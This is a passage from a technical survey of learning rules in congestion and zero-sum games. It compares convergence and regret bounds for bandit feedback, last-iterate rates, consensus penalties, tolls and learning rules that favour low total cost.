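As with the load-balancing rule, the interaction can raise $F$ in other games, but it is of order $\gamma^2$, so small enough steps still lower $F$. If $L$ limits how quickly the slope of $F$ can change, and the projection is left out, the average change in one round satisfies

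$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta F]\le-\gamma\,\|\nabla F\|^2+\tfrac{L}{2}\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2,$$

where $\hat g$ collects all agents' estimates. The last term contains the noise, which grows like $1/\mu$ as exploration becomes rarer.

This also explains the $\epsilon^5$ in the bounds. $F$ lies between 0 and $nmc_{\max}$, so its total fall over $T$ rounds is limited. The average of $\|\nabla F\|^2$ is then at most of order $1/(\gamma T)+\gamma/\mu$, ignoring $n$ and $m$. Exploitability is roughly proportional to the slope plus the exploration share, which makes it about

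$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\gamma T}+\frac{\gamma}{\mu}}+\mu.$$

With $\gamma=T^{-3/5}$ and $\mu=T^{-1/5}$, every part is of order $T^{-1/5}$, and reaching $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^5$ rounds.

Dadi and colleagues let $\gamma$ and $\mu$ shrink, but their convergence proof requires only that neither ever increases, so the calculation works equally well if both stay constant. Agents that know in advance what accuracy they want could fix both values and do without the round counter. The rule would then be fully distributed, because agents can calculate their marginals from their current route probabilities. Someone would still have to choose the two constants using $n$, $m$ and $c_{\max}$.

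### Most rounds, but not necessarily the last

Because the potential can fall by only a limited amount, agents can spend only a limited number of rounds where it is steep. This bounds how many rounds are far from equilibrium but not when they occur, so the theorems bound only the average exploitability.

Exploitability can rise while the potential falls. In the two-machine game, suppose $p=\tfrac12+u$ and $q=\tfrac12-u$. The potential is $2.5-2u^2$, and each agent could save $u-2u^2$ by switching to its better machine. As $u$ grows from 0.01 to 0.5, the potential falls throughout, but the possible saving rises from about 0.01 to 0.125, at $u=0.25$, before falling to zero. Agents that begin near the mixed equilibrium thus move away from equilibrium before they reach a better one.

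In larger games, agents may pass several such points, and noise can delay their departure from any of them. In 2023, Panageas and colleagues knew of no last-iterate convergence rate for congestion games unless agents start close enough to an equilibrium. Michou and colleagues later obtained a result for symmetric games, but it relies on observed loads.

### What the exponents mean in practice

The last column of the table shows the bounds for 10 agents and 20 roads, with $\epsilon=0.1$ and road costs of at most 1, ignoring all constants.

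| Rule | What an agent sees | Regret bound for one agent | Rounds until average exploitability is $\epsilon$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Cost per road | None | $n^{12}m^9/\epsilon^6$ | $5\times10^{29}$ |
| Cui and colleagues | Total cost | None | $n^{12}m^{12}/\epsilon^6$ | $4\times10^{33}$ |
| Panageas and colleagues | Cost per road | $m^2T^{4/5}$ | $n^{6.5}m^7/\epsilon^5$ | $4\times10^{20}$ |
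| Dadi and colleagues | Total cost | $m^{5.5}T^{4/5}$ | $n^{13.5}m^{13}/\epsilon^5$ | $3\times10^{35}$ |

Even at a million rounds per second, the smallest of these numbers of rounds would take about 13 million years. Dadi and colleagues' convergence rate is smaller than the earlier one for total costs only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(n^{1.5}m)$, or about 0.0016 in this example, though they present it as an improvement.

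For small networks, an older bound that depends on the number of routes is far better. Cui and colleagues list a bound of $Anm/\epsilon^6$ for independent projected policy gradient, where $A$ is the largest number of routes any agent has. If the 20 roads form ten stages of two roads each, there are 1,024 routes, and this bound gives about $2\times10^{11}$ rounds. With 10 agents and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound of Dadi and colleagues is smaller only beyond about 270 roads. The polynomial theorems show that exponential growth is avoidable, but not which rule is better for a network of ordinary size.

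The bounds are also much looser than they need to be. For example, Dadi and colleagues show that exploration adds at most $nmc_{\max}\mu$ to exploitability, then replace $nm$ with $4n^{2.5}m^4$ to simplify the next formula. With 10 agents and 20 roads, the replacement is about a million times larger.

Experiments suggest that agents using these rules learn much faster than the theorems guarantee. Panageas and colleagues tested their rule on a chain of road pairs with about half a million routes. With two agents, the exploitability of the average strategies fell roughly like $t^{-1/2}$. At that rate, reducing exploitability tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds, compared with 100,000 times under the bound. The final strategies also had low exploitability. But these agents saw the cost of each road, and Dadi and colleagues report no experiments with agents that see only the total cost.

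The rules that guarantee the group's convergence also have weaker regret bounds for individual agents. No agent can have regret above $mT$ when each road costs at most 1. With 20 roads, the bound of Dadi and colleagues falls below this trivial limit only after about $10^{29}$ rounds, and the bound of Panageas and colleagues after about three million. An older rule for total costs, GeometricHedge, has a regret bound of order $m^{1.5}\sqrt T$, which falls below the limit almost at once, but it has no known guarantee of convergence to Nash equilibrium in congestion games. Dadi and colleagues explain that the rules with the best regret use penalties that grow without limit near the edge of the strategy set, and that these penalties make the proven rate of convergence to equilibrium much slower.

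Part of the difficulty comes from decentralisation. Cui and colleagues also study a central planner that assigns everyone's routes and learns all their total costs. It needs about $n^2m^3/\epsilon^2$ rounds, or 80 million in the example.

### When some agents do something else

The convergence theorems assume that everyone uses the same rule with the same step sizes.

The theorems still apply if one driver always takes the same route. That driver adds one car to each road on that route, so the other drivers play a congestion game in which the cost of such a road is $C_e(k+1)$ when $k$ of them use it. Unequal step sizes should not be a serious problem either if they are small, because each agent's own step still lowers $F$ on average, but the published proofs do not cover this case.

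An agent that keeps changing routes can prevent convergence. In the two-machine game, suppose agent 2 alternates between A and B forever, while agent 1 learns slowly and uses each machine about half the time. Agent 1's cost averages about 1.5 per round, but it would have been 1 in every round if agent 1 had chosen the machine agent 2 was not using, so exploitability stays at about 0.5.

### Fast convergence near a strict equilibrium

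Agents can converge much faster if they start near a strict equilibrium and have more information. *Taming the Exponential Action Set* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies exponential weights with one weight per resource instead of one per action. Each action's probability is proportional to the product of its resources' weights.

If each action uses $k$ of the $m$ resources and an agent sees the cost of each one it used, its regret is at most of order $km\sqrt T$. This improves on EXP3 because the estimates are less noisy. Each time the agent sees a resource's cost, it learns about every action that uses that resource. An agent that picks 5 of 20 radio channels has 15,504 possible actions. The quantity that controls regret in the proof is at most $k+km=105$, whereas with a separate estimate for each action it could be about $k^2\times15{,}504$, or nearly 400,000.

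For their convergence theorem, Dong and colleagues assume that agents learn what every action would have paid and start close enough to a strict equilibrium. If agents see exact expected payoffs, each agent's distance from its equilibrium strategy after $t$ rounds is at most

$$2km\,e^{-M-\eta\Delta t},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $M$ measures how close the agents start, and $\Delta$ is the margin by which the equilibrium action beats the alternatives near the equilibrium. With noisy payoffs, the steps have to shrink. If they are proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between ½ and 1, the exponent grows like $t^{1-\alpha}$ instead of $t$, and the bound holds with high probability.

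The theorem also requires every set of $k$ resources to be an allowed action. This fits the choice of radio channels but not road networks, where a and b together do not form a route. Dong and colleagues leave open whether agents that see only their own costs can converge this fast without the rate depending on the number of actions.

### Packets in an edge network

*Totoro+* (Ching, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the Frank-Wolfe rule in a system for federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and send in model updates instead of the data. The updates travel through a tree of servers, and each node repeatedly chooses the next server. A node keeps probabilities only for the servers it could choose next, so it doesn't have to handle an exponential number of routes.

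A node keeps its strategy fixed while it sends $\tau$ packets, then updates it from the results. With $N$ nodes, exploitability summed over $T$ packets is at most of order $N^2T^{5/6}\log N$. Ching and colleagues extend this result to nodes whose updates are out of step by a limited amount, which adds a term to the bound that grows more slowly than $T$.

The test of the rule used 900 devices and 100 servers at real locations in Melbourne. Each node had between 20 and 100 Mbps of bandwidth, which it divided among the packets it was forwarding. Compared with the system's previous version, which learned link quality but ignored congestion, the new rule spread traffic more evenly, and its total delay grew much more slowly. Nearly all packets arrived within two seconds. Exploitability summed over packets grew more slowly than the number of packets, as the theorem predicts. However, a node's reward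 in this test depended on the data rate of the server it chose, so these results concern the choice of the next hop, not the delay of the whole route.

The exploration step in the published algorithm appears to contain an error. It selects the distribution that minimises the determinant of a matrix, which here is the product of the hop probabilities. That product reaches its minimum of zero when a node never tries one of the hops. The design that Cui and colleagues use would instead maximise the determinant, which here means giving every hop the same probability. Ching and colleagues report that this step takes a growing share of the running time as the number of nodes increases, although equal probabilities require no search.

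## How much one extra observation is worth

The polynomial bounds for routing hold on average over rounds, not in every round. Bounds for the latest round are harder to prove and depend on what agents see. In two-player zero-sum games, players can converge much faster if they see each other's actions as well as their own losses. In symmetric congestion games, agents that see how many others share their resources can converge at a known rate from any starting point.

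### Two games that are hard to tell apart

*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) studies zero-sum games in which each player sees only its own action and the resulting loss or gain. The main example has two actions per player. The table gives the probability that the row player loses 1 to the column player; otherwise, neither wins anything.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
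| Row 1 | $2/3-\varepsilon$ | $1/3+\varepsilon$ |
| Row 2 | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

The number $\varepsilon$ lies between $-1/12$ and $1/12$, and the row player does not know it. Only the row player has anything to learn, because the column player's equilibrium strategy is to use each column half the time, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. The row player should use row 1 with probability $1/(2-6\varepsilon)$, which is about 0.59 for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 0.43 for $\varepsilon=-0.05$.

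Suppose the column player uses column 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$. The row player's expected loss is then

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{\delta}{3}-2\delta\varepsilon\ \text{ on row 1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12-\tfrac{\delta}{3}\ \text{ on row 2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ appears only multiplied by $\delta$. If the column player always plays column 1, row 1 loses 61.7% of the time when $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 71.7% when $\varepsilon=-0.05$, and the row player can tell the two cases apart within a few hundred rounds. At $\delta=0.05$ the figures are 51.2% and 52.2%, and the row player needs about a hundred times as many rounds. When the column player reaches its equilibrium strategy, both figures are 50% and the row player learns nothing more about $\varepsilon$.

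### The cost of being close to equilibrium in every round

Let the *gap* be the sum of what the two players could gain by switching. The column player's deviation $\delta$ adds a gap proportional to its size, and confusing $\varepsilon$ with $-\varepsilon$ adds one proportional to $|\varepsilon|$. Ignoring constants, the row player can tell the two games apart once

$$\varepsilon^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t^2\ge 1.$$

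If $\delta_t$ shrinks like $t^{-a}$, with $a$ below ½, the sum grows like $T^{1-2a}$, so the row player's error is about $T^{a-1/2}$. The row player therefore approaches equilibrium more slowly when the column player approaches it faster. The two errors have the same order, $T^{-1/4}$, when $a=\tfrac14$.

The column player can reduce the average gap further by deviating only in rare rounds. Suppose it uses column 1 with certainty in a random share $t^{-1/3}$ of rounds and plays its equilibrium strategy in the rest. Its average gap is then of order $t^{-1/3}$, and the sum of $\delta_t^2$ grows like $T^{2/3}$, so the row player's error also falls to $T^{-1/3}$. But the root mean square gap is larger, of order $t^{-1/6}$, because squaring gives the rare bad rounds more weight.

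The limit therefore depends on how one averages over possible runs. Fiegel and colleagues prove that for any $p$ between 0 and 2, no rule can achieve

$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}_t^{\,p}]\bigr)^{1/p}\le\frac{4^{-1/p}}{118}\,t^{-1/(2+p)}$$

in all of these games, even if the bound only has to hold from some late round onwards. This gives $T^{-1/3}$ for the expected gap, with $p=1$, and $T^{-1/4}$ in mean square, with $p=2$. According to Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, $T^{-1/4}$ is also the best possible rate for guarantees that hold with high probability.

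Time-averaged strategies do better, with a gap of order $T^{-1/2}$. The column player can alternate between using only column 1 and only column 2. Its average strategy is then exactly the equilibrium strategy, yet every round gives the row player as much information as possible. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes $10^4$ rounds for the average strategies, $10^6$ for the latest strategies in expectation, and $10^8$ for the latest strategies in mean square.

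The theorem relies on the assumption that nobody, not even the column player, observes which column the column player draws. It allows the players to share random numbers and the row player to know the column player's mixed strategy. Ordinary rules such as EXP3, however, use the player's own draws. A column player that sees its draws can learn about $\varepsilon$, because if the row player uses each row half the time, column 1 wins with probability $\tfrac12-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$ and column 2 with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$. The column player could then communicate what it learned by adjusting its strategy according to an agreed code.

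Fiegel and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because the column player already knows its equilibrium strategy. They acknowledge that players could technically signal through their choice of strategies. The limit is best read as applying to players that do not.

### Seeing the opponent's action

A row player that sees which column was played can keep a separate average for each of the four combinations. When row 1 meets column 1, the row player loses with probability $2/3-\varepsilon$, regardless of $\delta$. Near equilibrium, each combination occurs in roughly a quarter of rounds, so the average for this one estimates $\varepsilon$ with an error that falls like $T^{-1/2}$. Fiegel and colleagues point out that players could estimate the whole table this way and play the equilibrium of their estimate, which would also reduce the gap to $T^{-1/2}$. This requires players to keep using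 every action regularly.

In many games, good players would soon stop using some actions. Hait and colleagues give the following example, where the entries are the row player's losses and $\varepsilon$ is small, positive and unknown.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | $-\varepsilon$ |
| Row 3 | 0 | $\varepsilon$ | 0 |

If the players use row 3 and column 3, each could gain $\varepsilon$ by switching to its second action. To discover this, they have to play row 2 against column 3 and row 3 against column 2, and both combinations have a gap of $1+\varepsilon$. In a game, the players can learn how good a combination is only by playing other combinations, which may be much worse. A single agent choosing among machines doesn't have this problem, because it learns how good a machine is by using it. If the players simply add some uniform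 exploration, the known bound is $T^{-1/4}$, even though they see each other's actions.

Hait and colleagues nevertheless achieve $T^{-1/2}$ with high probability, in every round. The players keep their strategies fixed within phases that double in length. After each phase they estimate the loss for every combination of actions and solve the estimated game with an added penalty, $\gamma\sum_i\log(1/x_i)$ for the row player and a similar one for the column player. This penalty, called a *log barrier*, grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. An action therefore becomes rare only if its estimated losses are clearly higher than those of the others, and this margin compensates for the larger error in its estimates. The players reduce $\gamma$ from phase to phase.

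With $d$ actions per player, the gap is of order $d^2/\sqrt t$, ignoring logarithms. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) reduces this to $\sqrt{d/t}$, which is the best possible up to logarithms. In Zhang's rule, the size of each update depends on both players' strategies. Each player can work out the other's strategy because both see the same actions and payoffs, start from the same strategies and use the same parameters. In effect, the two players run identical copies of one central algorithm. Hait and colleagues remark that whether their rule counts as uncoupled depends on the definition.

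### Rules for players that see only their own losses

Fiegel and colleagues' first rule from 2025 reaches the lower bound, up to logarithms, by separating exploration from good play. Both players run a variant of EXP3 in exploration rounds and play the average of their strategies from past exploration rounds in all others. They explore with probability $t^{-1/3}$, which is one round in ten by round 1,000 and one in a hundred by round one million. After $T$ rounds they have explored about $1.5\,T^{2/3}$ times, so the gap of their averages is of order $T^{-1/3}$. Exploration adds about the same amount to the expected gap.

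Both players must explore in the same rounds, so they share a random number $u$, drawn between 0 and 1 before play begins. They explore whenever $u$ plus the running total of the exploration probabilities passes a whole number. Drawing $u$ fixes the entire schedule, and rounds in which play may be far from equilibrium recur forever. The guarantee for a given round is an average over the possible values of $u$.

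Their second rule needs no shared random number. Each player pulls its strategy towards the uniform one with a strength of order $T^{-1/4}$, so it must know the total number of rounds $T$ in advance. The root mean square gap in round $t$ is bounded by a term of order $T^{1/4}/\sqrt t$. For $T=10^8$, ignoring constants, this bound is 0.01 in the last round and 0.1 in round one million, and it is uninformative for the first 10,000 rounds. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, observe that a guarantee for only the final round is easy to get, since players can run any no-regret rule for $T-1$ rounds and then play their average strategies in the last. Fiegel and colleagues also describe a version with repeated restarts that covers every round, but it again needs a shared random number.

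Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, remove both requirements. Each player updates its probabilities by

$$\frac{1}{x_\ell(t+1)}=\frac{1-\eta_t\tau_t}{x_\ell(t)}+\eta_t\,\hat c_\ell(t)-k_t,$$

where $\hat c_\ell(t)$ is the same importance-weighted loss estimate as in EXP3, $\tau_t$ is the strength of a pull towards the uniform strategy, and $k_t$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reciprocals come from the log barrier, and they prevent large jumps. Suppose an action has probability 0.01, the player takes it and loses 1, and $\eta=0.1$. The loss estimate is 100. EXP3 would multiply the action's odds by $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. Under the log barrier, the reciprocal rises from 100 to about 110, so the probability falls only to 0.009.

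The step $\eta_t$ shrinks like $t^{-3/4}$ and the pull $\tau_t$ like $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms. In each round the pull removes a share $\eta_t\tau_t$, or about $1/t$, of the squared error, while noise adds about $\eta_t^2=t^{-3/2}$. The squared error therefore shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$, and the gap like $t^{-1/4}$. The pull also moves the target away from the true equilibrium by about the same amount as this gap. The $t^{-1/4}$ bound holds in every round with high probability. The rule is completely uncoupled but not fully distributed, because each player needs to count rounds.

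Some special games allow faster rates. Hait and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Ito and co-authors showing that players who see only their own losses reach a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ if the game has a unique pure equilibrium. The constants in that bound depend on the game and can be arbitrarily large.

### Playing the average

Since average strategies converge faster than the latest ones, players could try to play the average. Cai and colleagues show how to do this with any no-regret rule. Each player runs the rule privately to produce hidden strategies $x^1,x^2,\dots$, and in round $t$ plays their average so far. But the rule's updates depend on how the player's actions would have done against the opponent's hidden strategy, which the player doesn't face because the opponent is also playing an average.

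With full information, a player can calculate this. If $\bar c^{\,t}$ lists the costs of its actions against the opponent's average, the costs against the hidden strategy are

$$c^t=t\,\bar c^{\,t}-\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}c^k.$$

In the two-machine game, for example, machine A costs $1+q$ if the opponent uses A with probability $q$. Suppose the opponent's hidden strategies are $q=1$ in round 1 and $q=0.2$ in round 2. The opponent actually plays $q=1$ and then $q=0.6$, so A costs 2 and then 1.6. From these two costs, the player computes $2\times1.6-2=1.2$, the cost of A against the hidden strategy $q=0.2$.

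The calculation works only if costs are linear in the other agents' strategies. Congestion games with linear costs meet this condition, but playing the average does not help much there because it need not approach a Nash equilibrium. Cai and colleagues' convergence results are for zero-sum games, including many-player games in which each player plays its neighbours in a network and all payoffs add up to zero.

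Players that see only their own payoffs have to estimate the costs. They keep the $t$-th average fixed for a phase of about $t^4$ rounds, mixing in a share $1/t$ of exploration. In phase $t$ the gap is of order $1/t$, and the first $t$ phases take about $t^5$ rounds, so after $T$ rounds the gap is of order $T^{-1/5}$. The players need no shared random numbers, but their phases must start and end together.

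*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to players that choose a point from a convex set, such as a way to divide a budget. It proves a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ with high probability. However, each player sees the exact payoff of the two chosen points. In a game with finitely many actions, this would mean seeing the expected payoff of the mixed strategies instead of the payoff of the actions drawn.

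Observing the expected payoff of a mixed strategy removes most of the noise. In phase $t$, each player uses its average strategy half the time, and otherwise moves a distance $t^{-2}$ from it towards a test point. It estimates the test point's payoff by dividing the difference between the two observed payoffs by $t^{-2}$. The only noise comes from the opponent's equally small moves, so it is still manageable after the division. If players saw the payoffs of randomly drawn actions instead, the division would greatly magnify the noise. Maiti and colleagues can therefore use phases of about $t^3$ rounds instead of $t^4$, and they stress that results for the two kinds of feedback are not directly comparable.

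The table compares the rules for finite games, using figures that Zhang compiled. The last column is for 10 actions per player and a gap of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Rule | Sees opponent's action | Gap after $t$ rounds | Rounds for gap $\varepsilon$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | No | $d^{1/5}t^{-1/5}$ | $d/\varepsilon^5$ | $10^6$ |
| Fiegel and colleagues, log barrier | No | $d^2t^{-1/4}$ | $d^8/\varepsilon^4$ | $10^{12}$ |
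| Hait and colleagues | Yes | $d^2t^{-1/2}$ | $d^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^6$ |
| Zhang | Yes | $d^{1/2}t^{-1/2}$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^3$ |

The log-barrier bound has a faster rate than Cai and colleagues' bound, but for 10 actions it is smaller only when $\varepsilon$ is below $10^{-7}$. Zhang worked out the log-barrier bound's dependence on $d$ from the proof. Fiegel and colleagues did not try to make that proof tight, but they expect the constants to be reasonable in practice.

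Hait and colleagues compared their rule with five others, including these two, in simulations of two security games between a defender and several attackers. The games had 61 by 21 and 39 by 35 actions. Over ten million rounds, their rule had the smallest gap in both games. For most of the rules, the gap shrank at about the theoretical rate.

### Congestion games in which agents also see the load

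Michou and colleagues study congestion games in which all agents choose from the same actions and every resource costs more with each additional user. After each round an agent sees the cost and load of each resource it used. They aim for the symmetric equilibrium, where every agent uses each resource with the same probability.

As long as all agents use identical strategies, the expected potential $F$ is lowest at this equilibrium. Without that restriction the equilibrium is a saddle point, like the even split in the two-machine game. If $u$ and $v$ are the two agents' deviations from ½, the potential there is

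$$F=2.5+\tfrac12(u+v)^2-\tfrac12(u-v)^2,$$

so it curves upwards when the agents move together and downwards when they move apart. Michou and colleagues correct the downward curve with a *consensus penalty*,

$$\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\|x_i-\bar x\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ holds agent $i$'s probability of using each resource and $\bar x$ is the average over agents. In the two-machine game the penalty is $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(u-v)^2$, so for $\rho>1$ the total is a bowl with its lowest point at the even split.

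In general, let $\delta_e$ and $\Delta_e$ be the smallest and largest amounts by which one more user can raise the cost of resource $e$. With $n$ agents, the penalty is strong enough if

$$\rho>\max_e\Bigl\{\delta_e+\frac n2(\Delta_e-\delta_e)\Bigr\}.$$

When cost is equal to load, any $\rho$ above 1 works for any number of agents. With 10 agents and a cost equal to the square of the load, one more user adds between 3 and 19 to the cost, so $\rho$ has to be above 83.

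The penalty adds $\rho(x_{i,e}-\bar x_e)$ to the cost that agent $i$ uses in its gradient step. At $p=0.6$ and $q=0.3$, agent 1's expected cost is 1.3 on A and 1.7 on B. With $\rho=2$, the adjusted costs are 1.6 and 1.4, so agent 1 moves towards B, even though its expected cost is higher there. Agent 2 moves towards A, where its expected cost is also higher. Each agent temporarily accepts a higher cost so that the two strategies become more alike.

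### Estimating the average strategy from the load

An agent does not know $\bar x_e$, but it can estimate it from the number of others it meets. If it used resource $e$ and the load was $L_e$, its estimate is

$$\hat x_e=\frac1n\Bigl[x_{i,e}+\frac{L_e-1}{x_{i,e}}\Bigr].$$

If the agent did not use the resource, the estimate is $x_{i,e}/n$. The division by $x_{i,e}$ is importance weighting, as in EXP3. In the example above, agent 1's estimate is about 1.133 in the 18% of rounds when it shares A with agent 2, and 0.3 in all other rounds. The average is 0.45, halfway between 0.6 and 0.3.

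Each agent explores in a share of rounds proportional to $t^{-1/3}$ and uses a step size proportional to $1/t$. From any starting point, the expected squared distance to the symmetric equilibrium falls like $t^{-2/3}$ and expected exploitability like $t^{-1/3}$. The strategies also converge with probability 1. The bounds grow only polynomially with the number of agents and resources, even if there are exponentially many routes.

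Exploration alone can account for the $t^{-1/3}$. Suppose one link costs its load and another costs its load plus 3. Both agents should always use the first link, but each uses the second in half of its exploration rounds, which costs it at least 2 more each time. Exploitability is therefore at least the exploration share.

To follow the rule, agents need to know much more than their own cost and strategy:

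- the number of agents and the set of actions they all share;
- the load on each resource they use, or its full cost table, from which they can work out the load;
- a value of $\rho$ that is large enough, which requires limits on how fast costs rise;
- a suitable step size, which depends on how strongly the adjusted potential curves;
- the number of the current round.

The convergence theorem also assumes that all agents use the rule, with the same $\rho$ and the same schedules.

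The agents may reach an equilibrium that a designer would not choose. In the two-machine game, each agent's average cost is 1.5 at the symmetric equilibrium and 1 when the agents use different machines. The difference matters less in large groups. With 100 agents on two identical machines, the average cost per agent is 50.5 at the symmetric equilibrium and 50 if the agents split evenly.

The $t^{-1/3}$ here is a rate that agents in symmetric congestion games can achieve when they see loads. It is unrelated to the $T^{-1/3}$ for zero-sum games, which is a limit for players who do not see their opponent's action. Fiegel and colleagues prove that limit with games that have no potential. Michou and colleagues do not prove that agents who don't see loads must be slower, so their theorem doesn't measure how much the observation is worth. The two lines of work also use different measures, since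 one adds up the players' possible gains and the other takes the largest.

### When the other agent does not cooperate

An agent that tries to match the average strategy can do badly against an opponent that never changes. Suppose agent 2 always uses machine A in the two-machine game. Agent 1 then pays 2 on A and 1 on B, so it should always use B. But if agent 1 uses A with probability $p$, the average probability of A is $(1+p)/2$, and the penalty pulls agent 1 towards it. The adjusted cost of A minus that of B is

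$$1+\rho(p-1),$$

which is zero at $p=1-1/\rho$. Michou and colleagues prove that agent 1's expected strategy converges to this value. Each use of A costs it 1 more than B would have, so its average regret per round approaches $1-1/\rho$ instead of zero.

With $\rho=2$, agent 1 uses A half the time and has an average cost of 1.5 per round, the same as if it chose its machine by coin flip. With $\rho=10$, its average cost is 1.9. A value of $\rho$ close to 1 limits the regret but makes the bowl shallower and slows convergence when everyone cooperates. For $\rho=1.1$, the regret is only about 0.09 per round, but the convergence bound requires a few hundred times as many rounds as for $\rho=2$.

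The routing rules of Panageas and colleagues and of Dadi and colleagues, by contrast, guarantee low regret whatever the other agents do, but their convergence bounds cover only average exploitability, at the slower rate of $T^{-1/5}$. An engineer who programs every radio in a network may prefer convergence in every round, while a driver who does not know how other drivers choose their routes has more reason to want low regret.

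Michou and colleagues suggest that an agent could get some of both by tracking its regret. If its estimated regret after $k$ rounds exceeds a threshold of order $k^{2/3}$, the order of expected regret when everyone follows the rule, the agent permanently drops the penalty and follows only its estimated costs. Cai and colleagues propose a similar switch for players with full information. Michou and colleagues prove no theorem about their version. An agent would also need to keep running totals of its costs, and if it switched by mistake, the convergence guarantee would no longer cover the other agents.

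## Sharing channels and machines at low total cost

Agents can reach an equilibrium whose total cost is higher than necessary. Suppose two agents choose between machine A, whose cost to each user equals its load, and machine B, which always costs 2. If both use A, each has a cost of 2 and would have the same cost on B, so neither gains by switching. If one moved to B, its own cost would stay at 2, but the other agent's would fall to 1, reducing the total from 4 to 3.

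### How costly an equilibrium can be

The price of anarchy in this game is 4/3. The general bound of 5/2 for linear costs has a short proof when each resource's cost equals its load. Let $k_r$ be the number of agents on resource $r$ at an equilibrium $a$, and $k_r^*$ the number at the cheapest combination $a^*$. At equilibrium, no agent gains by switching to its action in $a^*$, where it would find at most $k_r+1$ users on each resource, itself included. Adding this up over all agents gives

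$$C(a)=\sum_r k_r^2\le\sum_r k_r^*(k_r+1)\le\tfrac53\sum_r (k_r^*)^2+\tfrac13\sum_r k_r^2=\tfrac53C(a^*)+\tfrac13C(a),$$

where $C$ is the total cost. The second inequality holds because $y(z+1)\le(5y^2+z^2)/3$ for all whole numbers $y,z\ge0$. Rearranging gives $C(a)\le\tfrac52C(a^*)$.

Some games reach this bound. Suppose three agents are arranged in a circle, and each has its own green resource and blue resource. An agent can use its own two resources, or it can use the other two agents' blue resources and the next agent's green one. If all three use their own, each has a cost of 2 and the total is 6. If all three use the other option, every blue resource has two users and every green one has one, so each agent has a cost of 5 and the total is 15. An agent that switched to its own resources would be the third user of the blue one and the second user of the green one, so its cost would still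 be 5.

### Tolls

A toll can remove a bad equilibrium. On a resource with $k$ users and cost function $c$, charge each user

$$t(k)=(k-1)\bigl[c(k)-c(k-1)\bigr],$$

which is the extra cost that one user imposes on the others. In the example, two agents on A each pay a toll of 1, so A costs them 3 and either gains by moving to B. Once they have split up, neither pays a toll, and neither wants to move.

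An agent's cost plus its toll is $kc(k)-(k-1)c(k-1)$, which is the amount the agent adds to the total cost. When one agent switches, its cost plus toll therefore changes by the same amount as the total cost, so the total cost is a potential function of the game with tolls. Agents can use the same learning rules as before because the toll is part of the cost they observe.

Marden and colleagues tested this with simple experimentation, in which an agent occasionally tries another action and keeps it if its cost is lower. They simulated 1,000 drivers on a network with two roads whose delay is the number of users divided by 1,000, two roads with a constant delay of 1, and a link in the middle with no delay. Without tolls, nearly all drivers ended up using both roads that get congested, for a delay of 2 each and a total delay of about 2,000. With tolls, the total delay fell to about 1,500. The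 drivers gained almost nothing, since each had a delay of about 1.5 and paid a toll of about 0.5. The benefit is the toll revenue, which someone could return to them.

Setting a toll requires knowing how many agents use the resource and how much one more user adds to its cost. For linear costs the toll equals $c(k)-c(1)$, so it can be calculated from the current cost and the cost for a single user. A road operator could measure both without knowing anything about the rest of the network, but an agent that sees only its own cost can't tell how much of it to count as a toll. Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, accordingly describe congestion pricing as at least not fully decentralised.

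Tolls make the outcome with the lowest total cost an equilibrium, but Marden and colleagues warn that worse equilibria can remain. Suppose agent 1 can use machine P or Q, and agent 2 can use Q or R. P always costs 2, R always costs 2.5, and Q's cost to each user equals the number of agents using it. With agent 1 on Q and agent 2 on R, the total is 3.5. Switching to P would raise agent 1's cost from 1 to 2, and switching to Q would raise agent 2's from 2.5 to 3, including the toll, so neither moves. The total would be only 3 with agent 1 on P and agent 2 on Q.

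### Rules that favour low total cost

Instead of changing the costs, a designer can change how agents decide to settle. In trial-and-error learning with moods, the equilibrium depends on which actions discontent agents happen to accept. Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, make acceptance less likely when the cost is high. In terms of costs, their rule works as follows:

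1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action, but experiments with a small probability $\varepsilon^c$.
2. A discontent agent picks an action at random.
3. If a content agent's action and cost both match its benchmarks, it stays content. Otherwise, and whenever it is discontent, it adopts the latest action and cost $r$ as benchmarks and becomes content with probability $\varepsilon^{r/M}$, where $M$ is the highest possible cost. If it does not become content, it is discontent.

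Even a fall in cost unsettles a content agent. When all agents are content, a single experiment is usually enough to make everyone discontent, and this happens about equally often in every settled state. To settle again, each agent has to accept its cost, which has a combined probability of

$$\varepsilon^{r_1/M}\cdots\varepsilon^{r_n/M}=\varepsilon^{(r_1+\dots+r_n)/M}.$$

The agents therefore settle most easily where their total cost is lowest, whether or not that is an equilibrium. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the share of rounds they spend at minimum total cost goes to 1.

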